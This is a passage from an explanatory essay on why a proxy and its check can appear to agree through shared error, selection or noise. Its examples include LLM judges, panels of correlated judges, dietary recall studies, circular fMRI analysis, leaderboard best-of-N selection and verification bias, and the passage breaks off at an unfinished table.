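A judge's errors are partly habits and partly slips. A habit, such as overrating code with long comments, affects a submission every time the judge scores it, while a slip would not recur. If one judge produces both scores, the errors are $a=h+e_1$ and $b=h+e_2$, where $h$ is the effect of the judge's habits on a submission and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unrelated slips of equal variance. The shared error is then the part of the error variance that comes from habit:

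$$c=\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

If habits make up 80 per cent of the error variance, $c$ is 0.8, as in the earlier example where a mediocre proxy produced the same correlation as a sound one.

When the judge is a language model, $c$ can be higher still, because the model may repeat its mistakes almost every time. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, collected 2,160 conversations in which AI agents handled requests from airline and retail customers. A language model judged each transcript as a pass or a fail. When it judged transcripts again, it gave the same verdict in 98.2 per cent of cases. But it agreed in only 56.2 per cent of cases with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the customer database with the correct state.

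Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the benchmark, so Im also had two people label 120 of the conversations. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database against policy, for example by cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when Im gave it the policy document. A stronger model passed 6 without the document. With it, the model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. Eleven cases are too few for a precise error rate, but a team that used the original judge for both the proxy and the check would see about 98 per cent agreement despite these errors.

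A different judge helps only to the extent that its habits differ from the first judge's. If the two judges have habits $h_P$ and $h_M$, the covariance of those habits replaces $\sigma_h^2$ in the numerator of $c$. If every judge in the company's pool has the same habit, that habit belongs to $U$ and does not show up in $c$, like the missing requirement about full disks in the earlier example. The company would need a judge from outside the pool to fix this.

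### When the target's judge knows the proxy score

Now suppose the engineers see the model's score and shift their grades towards it. If $P$ is measured from its mean, their grades are

$$M=T+\kappa P+e,$$

where $\kappa$ is how far a one-point difference in the proxy moves the grade and $e$ is the engineers' own noise. The error in the target measure is now $b=\kappa P+e$, and the covariance becomes

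$$\mathrm{Cov}(P,M)=\mathrm{Cov}(P,T)+\kappa\sigma_P^2.$$

The extra term includes $\kappa\sigma_U^2$, from the proxy's signal, and $\kappa\sigma_a^2$, from its error. The simple formula for $r$ relies on $b$ being independent of $U$, so it doesn't apply here.

A proxy unrelated to the target can still correlate with engineers' grades if the engineers see the proxy score before grading. Suppose each grade is $T+\kappa P+e$, where $T$ is the target, $P$ is the proxy, $e$ is the engineer's noise, and $\kappa=0.5$ is the shift towards the proxy. If $T$, $P$ and $e$ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the variance of the grades is $1+0.25+1=2.25$, and the correlation between proxy and grades is $0.5/1.5=0.33$. Averaging grades from more engineers who have all seen the score makes the problem worse, because it removes their noise but not their common shift towards the proxy, so the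 correlation rises towards 0.45. Hiding the score until the engineers have finished grading sets $\kappa$ to zero and is much easier than finding judges with different habits.

Personnel researchers use the broader term "criterion contamination" for errors of this kind. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), which examined how the US military validates its aptitude tests, applied the term to any irrelevant factor that affects the criterion. According to the report, contamination is most serious when that factor also correlates with the predictor. A judge who knows the proxy score is the extreme case, because the irrelevant factor is the predictor itself.

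Contamination can occur without any such knowledge. The military had traditionally validated its aptitude tests against training grades, which came largely from written exams. These exams may depend on verbal ability more than the job does. If so, an aptitude test that also rewards verbal ability would predict training grades better than it predicts soldiering. For Marine riflemen, a composite of aptitude scores correlated at 0.51 with a practical test of land navigation but only at 0.13 with live rifle fire. The rifle test was less repeatable, but correcting both figures for test-retest reliability still gives about 0.60 and 0.19. This gap shows how much a test's apparent validity can depend on what the criterion includes, though it isn't contamination, because both skills are part of the job.

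### Diet questionnaires and the OPEN study

Nutrition research provides one of the clearest human examples of a shared judge because, for a few nutrients, it has a target measure that does not depend on memory. Large studies of diet and disease often use a food frequency questionnaire, which asks people how often they eat each item on a long list. Researchers commonly check it against 24-hour recalls, in which people report everything they ate and drank the day before. The questionnaire is the proxy, the recall is the target measure, and the target is the person's usual intake.

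Both instruments use the same judge, the person who ate the food, even though they look quite different. Someone who underestimates portions or is reluctant to report biscuits on one may well do the same on the other.

*Electronic 12-Hour Dietary Recall (e-12HR)* (2018), a nutrition study that tested a phone app for recording food, says it is crucial that the compared methods' errors be as independent as possible, because otherwise researchers may credit a method with validity it lacks. The study still had to compare the app with a questionnaire and food records, which are also self-reports. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (2017) explains that a comparison with such an "alloyed gold standard" can establish only relative validity.

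Recovery biomarkers can avoid this problem. The National Cancer Institute's *Evaluating the Measurement Error Structure of Self-Report Dietary Assessment Instruments* defines these as biological products so directly related to intake that researchers can estimate intake from them without systematic bias. Only a few exist. To measure energy intake, researchers have a person drink doubly labelled water, which contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body as water, while the oxygen leaves both as water and as carbon dioxide. Researchers use the difference between the rates at which they leave to calculate how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and from that how much energy they used. For someone whose weight is stable, this equals the energy they ate. Nitrogen in the urine is a recovery biomarker for protein intake.

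The Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition (OPEN) study compared these biomarkers with the self-reports. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Observing Protein & Energy Nutrition (OPEN) Study*, the study ran from 1999 to March 2000 with 484 men and women aged 40 to 69 from Montgomery County, Maryland. Participants completed two questionnaires and two recalls, took a dose of doubly labelled water, and collected their urine for two 24-hour periods.

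In *Using intake biomarkers to evaluate the extent of dietary misreporting*, Subar, Kipnis and colleagues (2003) found that men under-reported their energy intake by 31 to 36 per cent on questionnaires and by 12 to 14 per cent in recalls. Women under-reported theirs by 34 to 38 per cent on questionnaires and by 16 to 20 per cent in recalls. A researcher with only the two self-reports would have seen the men's questionnaires fall roughly 24 per cent below their recalls, and would have taken that for the whole error when the real shortfall was about a third.

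Studies of disease depend more on whether the questionnaire separates people who eat more from people who eat less. Epidemiologists summarise this with an attenuation factor, $\alpha=\mathrm{Cov}(P,T)/\sigma_P^2$. If the true relative risk between two levels of intake is 2, meaning that the disease is twice as likely at one level as at the other, it will appear as about $2^{\alpha}$ in a study that uses the questionnaire. Replacing true intake with a reference measure $M=T+b$ gives

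$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,M)}{\sigma_P^2}=\alpha+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,b)}{\sigma_P^2}.$$

Random noise in the recalls does not bias this estimate, because the formula does not include the variance of $M$. Error that the recalls share with the questionnaire does bias it, making the questionnaire appear to preserve more of the effect than it does.

Kipnis, Subar and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of dietary measurement error*, estimated the loss with the OPEN biomarkers. For energy and for protein, a true relative risk of 2 would appear as 1.1 or less, so $\alpha$ is at most 0.14. For protein adjusted for total energy intake, it would appear as about 1.3. A study that used the recalls as the reference could underestimate the true attenuation by up to 60 per cent, with the largest underestimate for energy-adjusted protein.

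*Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment* (2001) had already found signs of the same problem in 160 women in Cambridge, England. A model that allowed the biases in the two self-reports to correlate implied 51 per cent more attenuation than the standard approach. A study of diet and disease would need 2.3 times as many participants as a result, because the required number grows roughly with the square of the attenuation ($1.51^2 \approx 2.3$).

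A larger body of data supports the finding about correlations. *Evaluation of the 24-Hour Recall as a Reference Instrument* (2017) pooled five large biomarker studies and found that recalls substantially overstated the questionnaires' correlations with true intake for every dietary component examined. The recalls greatly overstated the attenuation factors for energy and sodium, but hardly overstated those for nutrient densities, which express a nutrient relative to total energy. In OPEN, by contrast, energy-adjusted protein was the worst case, so the 60 per cent figure should not be generalised. The calibration equations from the recalls also failed to capture how misreporting depended on body mass index, as one would expect if heavier people misreport in similar ways on both instruments.

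The pooled study also supports keeping the recalls. In disease models that included energy and at least one nutrient, adjusting with the recalls reduced the predicted bias in the nutrients' relative risks on average, compared with no adjustment, but left the bias for energy unchanged. A reference that shares some error with the questionnaire can therefore improve a later analysis, even though it makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is.

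In *Measurement error affecting web and paper based dietary assessment* (2022), a single recall was only slightly more accurate than a questionnaire. Excluding energy, the average correlation with true intake was 0.34 for a single recall, 0.31 for a questionnaire and 0.53 for a food record. Averaging several recalls reduces the noise from unusual days, and *The development and validation of a digital food-frequency questionnaire* (2026) compared its questionnaire with the average of six. But a person who forgets to report biscuits may do so on all six days, and most of what people eat has no known recovery biomarker to check the recalls against.

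### The dispute over common method variance

Psychologists use the term common method variance for variation that two measures share because of the measurement method, for instance because the same person answered both questionnaires. They disagree about how much harm it does.

In *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003) presented these biases as a serious and widespread problem that can inflate or deflate the relationships researchers report. They compiled remedies and advised getting the predictor and the criterion from different sources where possible. In the notation used here, they warned that the term with $c$ may be large.

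Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research*, thought the worry that self-report inflates correlations had become something like an urban legend. If self-report by itself inflated correlations, he argued, any two self-reported variables should show some minimum correlation, but many are nearly unrelated. This is good evidence against a fixed amount of inflation in every questionnaire. A particular method could still distort a particular pair of measures, and Spector himself held that bias depends on the constructs as well as the method. For example, two questions about embarrassing habits may share an error that doesn't affect a question about age.

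In *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions*, Lance, Dawson and colleagues (2010) reanalyzed published tables of the kind Campbell and Fiske introduced. They found that shared methods inflated correlations but measurement error lowered them by a similar amount, so on average the observed correlations were close to those between the underlying traits.

The formula shows what has to be true for this to happen. If both measures have the same signal share $R$, then

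$$r=\rho R+c(1-R),$$

which equals $\rho$ only if $c=\rho$. Nothing makes the shared error in a given study match the true agreement. Take two studies with $R=0.7$. One has a true agreement of 0.1 and a shared error of 0.7, so it reports 0.28. The other has a true agreement of 0.8 and a shared error of 0.2, and reports 0.62. The average of the two reported correlations is 0.45, and so is the average of the two true ones. But the first study makes an almost useless proxy look nearly three times as good as it is, and the second makes a good one look mediocre.

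So Lance and colleagues' result is reassuring about a research literature as a whole, but much less so for someone checking a single proxy. It also concerns correlations between different traits in organisational research, and a check of a proxy against its own target may behave differently. Statistical corrections made afterwards have a poor record too. In *A tale of three perspectives*, Richardson, Simmering and Sturman (2009) tested three techniques for detecting or correcting common method variance on simulated data, and only one had some value. That technique needs a marker, an additional variable that should be related to the others only through the method. To the extent that it works, it does so because the marker adds information that the two original scores lack.

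### Correlated errors and favouritism in AI judges

Switching to a different language model as judge may leave the source of error in place, just as switching instruments may when people report their own diets. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce a match 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models did too, even when their developers and architectures differed, so a company can't count on avoiding the problem by buying its judge from a competitor.

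Simple agreement is a poor measure of this similarity, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and make unrelated errors. They would agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2/3=65$ per cent of questions. If they in fact agree on 80 per cent, the excess is 15 points out of a possible 35, so their similarity is about 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

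They then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them, using questions with known answers so that they could hold each model's real accuracy constant. Without this control, similarity and score could be correlated simply because a strong judge may resemble strong models, which deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, judges still gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own. This is better evidence of favouritism than the common observation that a model prefers its own writing, since that writing might actually be better. However, the control requires an answer key, and accuracy does not cover everything a judge might legitimately reward.

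Training data can also introduce favouritism. Developers often train a model on answers that a larger model wrote, then use a larger model to judge the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained student models on answers from different teacher models and had the teachers judge the students against each other. The teachers tended to favour their own students. Li and colleagues also found bias towards related students when the judge was derived from the teacher or belonged to the same model family.

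Their comparison controls for answer quality without an answer key. Suppose student A beats student B in 60 per cent of comparisons when A's teacher judges, and in 45 per cent when B's teacher judges. Both judges read the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain the 15-point difference. The right figure need not be halfway between, because one teacher may be fair and the other biased. Both may also share another bias, such as a liking for long answers, which would move both figures in the same direction and not show up in the difference.

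The agent's training history therefore matters as well as the choice of judge. If the company trained the agent on code from one model, used that model's quality score as the proxy, and used a sibling model's grades as the target measure, both scores could rise because the agent had learned the first model's style.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A common response is to use a panel of judges and average their scores. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Let each of $k$ judges have an error variance of $v$, and let every pair of judges have errors that correlate at $q$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

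$$\frac{kv+k(k-1)qv}{k^2}=\frac{v}{k}\,[1+(k-1)q].$$

The average of $n$ judges with unrelated errors would have an error variance of $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)q}.$$

Nine judges with $q=0.5$ are worth $9/(1+8\times0.5)=1.8$ independent ones. However many judges the company adds, the number can't exceed $1/q$, which here is 2.

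Real panels do little better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine models, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95 per cent interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, and these were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an equivalent of 3.51 for ten open-weight models.

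| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective judges | Ceiling, $1/q$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 9 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.51 | 4.9 |

Using judges from different model families helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. Even if all 21 judges had come from different families, a correlation of 0.34 would have made them worth only 2.7 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found that model family, prompt style and training seed did not by themselves explain the shared errors. On one dataset, the error correlation was also 0.19 higher within families than across them, but the panel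 was still worth only 3.36 independent judges.

Panels can still be useful despite these figures, and the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. But an analyst who counts every vote as separate evidence will underestimate the uncertainty. If ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers, treating the 1,000 votes as independent gives a standard error about 1.7 times too small, assuming the error correlation implied in the table.

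The estimates of $q$ are also imperfect because they count any departure from the answer key as a judge's error. If the key is wrong on an item, nine judges who correctly reject its answer look the same as nine judges who share a mistake. The key might be wrong on some of the 51 items, in which case the panel is better than it appears.

A larger panel also does nothing to separate the target measure from the proxy. Suppose the judge for the proxy is another language model, whose errors correlate at $q$ with those of each panel member. The covariance between its error and the panel's average error is $qv$ whatever the size of the panel, while the variance of the panel's error falls to $v/n_{\text{eff}}$. The shared error is therefore

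$$c=\frac{qv}{\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{v/n_{\text{eff}}}}=q\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

With $q=0.5$, going from one judge to nine raises $c$ from 0.5 to 0.67. If the true agreement is also 0.5, and signal and error have equal variance in each judge's scores, the observed correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.57. In both cases, half of the observed correlation comes from shared error. The company would see its proxy agree better with a more careful target measure, but would learn nothing new about whether the proxy is sound.

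Some evaluators rely on agreement among models because they distrust human ratings. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional support. They put agreement between human raters at only about 0.45 and, in place of a human standard, offered evidence that judges from different families agree on the rankings, that the results recur with other judges, and that the scores reproduce a known ordering of older and newer models. Changing the judge moved the scores about fifteen times as much as running the same judge again, so they had good reason to use several. Their five judges had correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 individually and about 0.84 as an ensemble.

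But an average of five judges' scores would have a reliability of about 0.83 if the scores correlated at 0.5 with each other, whether the cause was the quality of the support or a taste the judges shared. The known ordering of models is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the panel, although a bias towards the style of newer models could also reproduce it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not replace a human pilot with the same scoring guide. On a set of conversations between people, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings was about 0.40, and a different statistic that fully allows for ties gave 0.15. Huang and colleagues attribute the low figure to human ratings bunched at the top of a five-point scale. If they are right, the human ratings are a weak target measure, but we cannot tell whether they are right from the models' agreement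 with one another.

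## When proxy and target measure share a selection rule

Even when the proxy and target measure use separate tasks and separate judges, errors that are unrelated across all cases can become related among the cases being compared if those cases were chosen based on their scores.

Suppose that test scores and engineers' grades are unrelated, so $r=0$ across all submissions. An analyst drops every submission on which the two differ by more than one standard deviation, assuming it was mislabelled. If both scores are normally distributed, about half the submissions remain, and among those $r$ is 0.73. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write and review papers, lists removing outliers with a criterion chosen after the fact as a form of circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to decide what to analyse and to draw their conclusion.

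### Choosing and evaluating on the same data

Much of the literature on circular analysis comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers usually select a few for closer study. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows what can happen when researchers select voxels using the same data they then analyse.

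In an example from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected the voxels that responded differently across conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the category of object and the type of judgement with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

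The voxels were selected using all the runs, so splitting the data into odd and even runs did not provide an independent test. The selection favoured voxels whose random fluctuations happened to match the conditions in both halves. With independent selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to chance for the type of judgement and to about 75 per cent for the category of object, which was still statistically significant. The circular analysis had given similar figures for a real finding and a spurious one.

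The effect also occurs when the data contain a real signal. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D. They located the region by selecting voxels with more activity under A than under D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The test found a false difference in 20 of 100 simulations, rather than the expected 5 per cent, because voxels whose readings under A were high by chance were more likely to be selected.

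They checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 (42 per cent) contained a circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that these papers were wrong, since the main claim might not depend on the circular result and the distortion might be small.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) found the problem using Spearman's formula. They estimated that personality measures seldom have a reliability above 0.8 and fMRI measures seldom above 0.7, so even a perfect relationship between a trait and a brain region should produce a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.8\times0.7}$, just under 0.75. Many published correlations were higher, including one of 0.96.

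Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 of these studies, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from this group. Vul and colleagues also applied the same procedure to the stock market. They compared the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, kept the stocks that matched best, and got an average correlation of −0.87.

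Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step way to find regions that correlate with a trait, and that the survey had only covered how researchers plotted their data. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and thought it cast suspicion on sound methods. These are good defences of the claim that some correlation exists, provided the search used a strict enough threshold. But they don't show that its reported size is accurate, and anyone checking a proxy wants to know the size.

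Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples. With 20 people and a significance threshold of 0.005, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to count as significant. If the true value is 0.4, only samples that overestimate it by chance reach significance, and in Yarkoni's simulation the significant correlations averaged 0.69. This happens even if the researchers chose the brain regions in advance. The disagreement is partly about words, because reporting only significant results also selects on the data used for the estimate. So the company with the coding agents will still get inflated correlations if it chooses the submissions in advance but compares ten proxies with the engineers' grades and reports only the strongest correlations.

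Vul and Kriegeskorte later joined three other participants in the debate to write *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. The five agreed that slight distortions were common, that severe errors were less so, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size. They disagreed on whether to publish such estimates at all. They also agreed that what counts as independent data depends on the claim. A claim about people in general requires new people, whereas a claim about the people already in the study requires only new measurements of them. Likewise, a company that picks its best agent on 100 tasks can rerun the agent on those tasks to check whether the first run was lucky, but it needs new tasks to check whether those 100 happened to suit the agent.

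### The best of several variants on a leaderboard

A developer can make the same mistake by testing several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishing only the highest score. Suppose $N$ versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of $s$. The highest score exceeds their true score by $e_N s$ on average, where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This expected maximum is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

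On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many versions privately and could choose which one to publish. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

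Because they couldn't see the scores of those versions, they ran their own small experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the best of several scores benefits from noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way. If they are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so publishing the better of two identical copies would add 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about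 22.

LMArena put the effect at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the experiment if the standard error is about 5 points, as it could be with more votes per version. Singh and colleagues had published a simulation with much larger gains, but their paper describes it inconsistently. One passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job.

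In theory, the real gain and the luck are easy to separate. Suppose that the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each measured score has a standard error of 10. The signal share is $400/500=0.8$. The highest measured score is on average $1.54\times\sqrt{500}=34.4$ points above the mean of all versions. Of these points, 80 per cent, or 27.5, are real and 6.9 are luck. Much of the gain may therefore be real, as the operators argue, but the published score is still too high, as Singh and colleagues argue.

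But "real" here only means that visitors to the site would go on preferring that version. Singh and colleagues note that a developer's final candidates often excel at different tasks, and that a clear lead on the leaderboard can settle which one to release. If one candidate is better at mathematics and another writes in a livelier style, and visitors reward style, then picking the winner selects for style. Fresh votes will confirm the choice, because they come from the same kind of visitor. They remove the luck, which is part of $a$, but not the difference between what visitors like and what the developer wants, which is part of $U$. (Training a model on the votes, rather than merely choosing among finished versions, can widen that difference further.)

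The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately. If a developer then releases one of them, the site marks its score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. This helps, but only slowly if the earlier votes still count. A score inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be inflated by about 6.6 points after 2,000 more.

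The two sides also dispute whether the site favoured large developers. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, while LMArena says that any developer could ask for them and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on it. Choosing the best score inflates the result regardless of who is right about access.

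### Reviewing mainly what the proxy approved

Engineers' time is expensive, so a company may prefer to spend it reviewing code that has passed the tests. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 submissions and the company wants to know what share of the good ones its tests pass. The tests pass 500, of which 400 are good, and fail 500, of which 200 are good. The engineers review all 500 passes but only 50 of the failures, chosen at random, and find that 20 of those 50 are good.

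| | Good, all submissions | Bad, all submissions | Good, reviewed | Bad, reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Failed | 200 | 300 | 20 | 30 |

The tests passed 400 of the 420 good submissions that the engineers reviewed, or 95 per cent, but only 400 of all 600 good submissions, or 67 per cent. The engineers made no mistakes, but the 95 per cent figure is wrong because they never saw most of the good code that the tests rejected.

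The same reviews make the tests look worse at rejecting bad code than they are. The tests appear to reject 30 of 130 bad submissions (23 per cent), when they actually reject 300 of 400 (75 per cent). A company could conclude that its tests are far too lenient when they are rejecting a third of the good code.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive screening test are more likely to have the definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. An analyst estimates the share of good cases separately for each result of the test, and then applies it to everyone with that result. Here, 40 per cent of the reviewed failures were good, which implies 200 good submissions among all 500 failures. Equivalently, the analyst divides each reviewed case by the probability that it would get a review. Each pass counts once,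 and each reviewed failure counts ten times because only one in ten had a review:

$$\frac{400\times1}{400\times1+20\times10}=\frac{400}{600}=67\%.$$

The corrected estimate is less precise, because 50 reviews stand for 500 submissions. It could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 75 per cent, depending on which failures the engineers reviewed by chance. It also assumes that the choice of which failures to review was unrelated to their quality. If the engineers had instead reviewed 50 failures that colleagues complained about, they might have found 40 good ones. The same calculation would then give 400 good submissions among the failures and an estimate of 50 per cent, which is too low.

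If the engineers review no failures, they have no data on failures to reweight. Between 0 and 500 of the failures could be good, so the tests might pass anywhere from 44 to 100 per cent of the good submissions. Reviewing the passes more carefully, or collecting a million more of them, would not narrow that range. An analyst could assume that submissions that barely failed resemble those that barely passed, but then the answer for the remaining failures would come from the assumption. The engineers could instead review fifty randomly chosen failures, which would take little work.

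Sometimes the review rate is zero because the outcome doesn't exist. The company can learn how hard code is to maintain only by putting it into the product, just as a bank can learn whether someone repays a loan only by lending them the money. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists this problem, called selective labels, among five sources of bias in the outcomes used to train and judge predictive models.

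Guerdan and colleagues point out two complications that also affect the weighting. People often decide using information that is missing from the records, as when a physician has just seen a patient's test results. An accepted case may therefore differ in quality from a rejected case with the same recorded score. The decision may also change the outcome. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve their health while raising their medical costs, so someone who uses costs as a proxy for ill health would think the patient had got worse. In the company, colleagues may repair the code once it is in the product, and its later record would then overstate the quality of the agent's original submission.

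### Restricted range

Reviewing only what the proxy approved can also make a good proxy look bad. A company that reviews only high-scoring submissions removes most of the differences in test score. Grades still vary as much as before among submissions with the same test score, so that variation makes up a larger share of the total variance in grades, which weakens the correlation between test scores and grades.

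Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the proxy among the selected cases divided by its standard deviation among all cases. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation among the selected cases is

$$r_{\text{selected}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

The company with the sound proxy found a correlation of 0.569 across all its submissions. Suppose the scores are normally distributed. If the company had reviewed only the half with the highest test scores, $u$ would have been 0.60 and the correlation 0.39. If it had reviewed only the top tenth, $u$ would have been 0.41 and the correlation 0.27. The company might well have concluded that the tests stop working for good code, even though neither the tests nor the reviews had changed.

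The slope of the line survives this kind of selection. A submission with ten more points on the tests would still get the same increase in its expected grade, which makes the slope a better statistic to compare between a selected group and a full one. The company could also solve the formula for $r$, since it has test scores for every submission and therefore knows $u$. That would depend on the line staying straight among the submissions that nobody reviewed. (A real flattening at the top would be divergence, and a correlation from the top tenth alone can't distinguish it from restricted range.)

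Selecting on both measures can even reverse the sign of the correlation between them. Suppose that half of all submissions pass the tests, that engineers like half, and that the two are unrelated. If the company's archive keeps a submission when it passes the tests or an engineer likes it, the archive contains three equally large groups: submissions that passed and were liked, those that only passed, and those that were only liked. The correlation in the archive is −0.5, because engineers liked every archived submission that failed the tests.

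### One filter for both sets of tasks

A selection rule may remove entire tasks. Say the company starts with 1,000 tasks from its own backlog and keeps the 700 for which three engineers agree on what a correct solution must do. It randomly draws separate proxy and target sets from those 700, then uses the tests to score the proxy set and has the engineers judge the target set. Although the two sets share no tasks or judges, both exclude the unclear requests that make up 30 per cent of the company's work.

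| Share of code fit to use | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear tasks (70 per cent of the work) | 80% | 75% |
| Unclear tasks (30 per cent of the work) | 30% | 60% |
| All the company's work | 65% | 70.5% |

Apart from chance, a sound test suite and careful engineers will agree that agent A is better, which is true on clear tasks. Agent B is better on the company's actual work, perhaps because it asks what the customer meant instead of guessing. The shared filter hides this ranking error. It also hides the gap between each agent's performance on clear tasks and on the actual work, which is 15 points for A and 4.5 for B. If every filter the company would consider drops unclear tasks, this bias belongs to $U$ and to the error $b$, like the missing requirement about full disks.

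Companies have good reasons to filter tasks, because those that nobody can grade consistently add mostly noise, and some hard tasks are broken. But in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a rule that dropped every task o3 had struggled with would have removed 82 tasks with serious flaws and 56 in which reviewers found none. Those 56 may be the benchmark's most useful tasks for distinguishing strong models.

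Fixing the filter before seeing any results would stop the company from adjusting it to favour an agent, but it would not bring the missing tasks back. The company would do better to keep the 300 discarded tasks and have the engineers grade each agent on a random 50 of them. As with the failed submissions, each graded task would then represent several, in this case six. Agent A would probably do visibly worse on these than agent B. But if the engineers can't agree on what counts as a good solution to an unclear task, their grades will be noisy, and the noise could look like divergence. Noise in the filter can have a similar effect, as it did with ImageNet-v2, a test set built to match an older collection of labelled photographs.

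## How noise in the target measure looks like divergence

Suppose the company has an excellent proxy. Its tests rank submissions by fitness, apart from a little luck in which tests it happened to run, so the true agreement $\rho$ is 1 and the signal share $R_P$ is 0.9. Its engineers grade in a hurry, and only 40 per cent of the variance in their grades is signal. Their errors have nothing to do with the tests' errors, so $c=0$ and

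$$r=1\times\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}=0.60.$$

An analyst who squares this correlation would report that the tests explain 36 per cent of the variation in quality, and might advise the company to replace them. If the grades had been free of error, the same tests would have correlated with them at 0.95.

### Which statistics the noise distorts

Noise distorts other common measures of agreement in the same way. The table compares the tests with true fitness and with the noisy grades, assuming that all scores are normally distributed and that one point of average test score corresponds to one point of fitness.

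| Statistic | Against true fitness | Against the noisy grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
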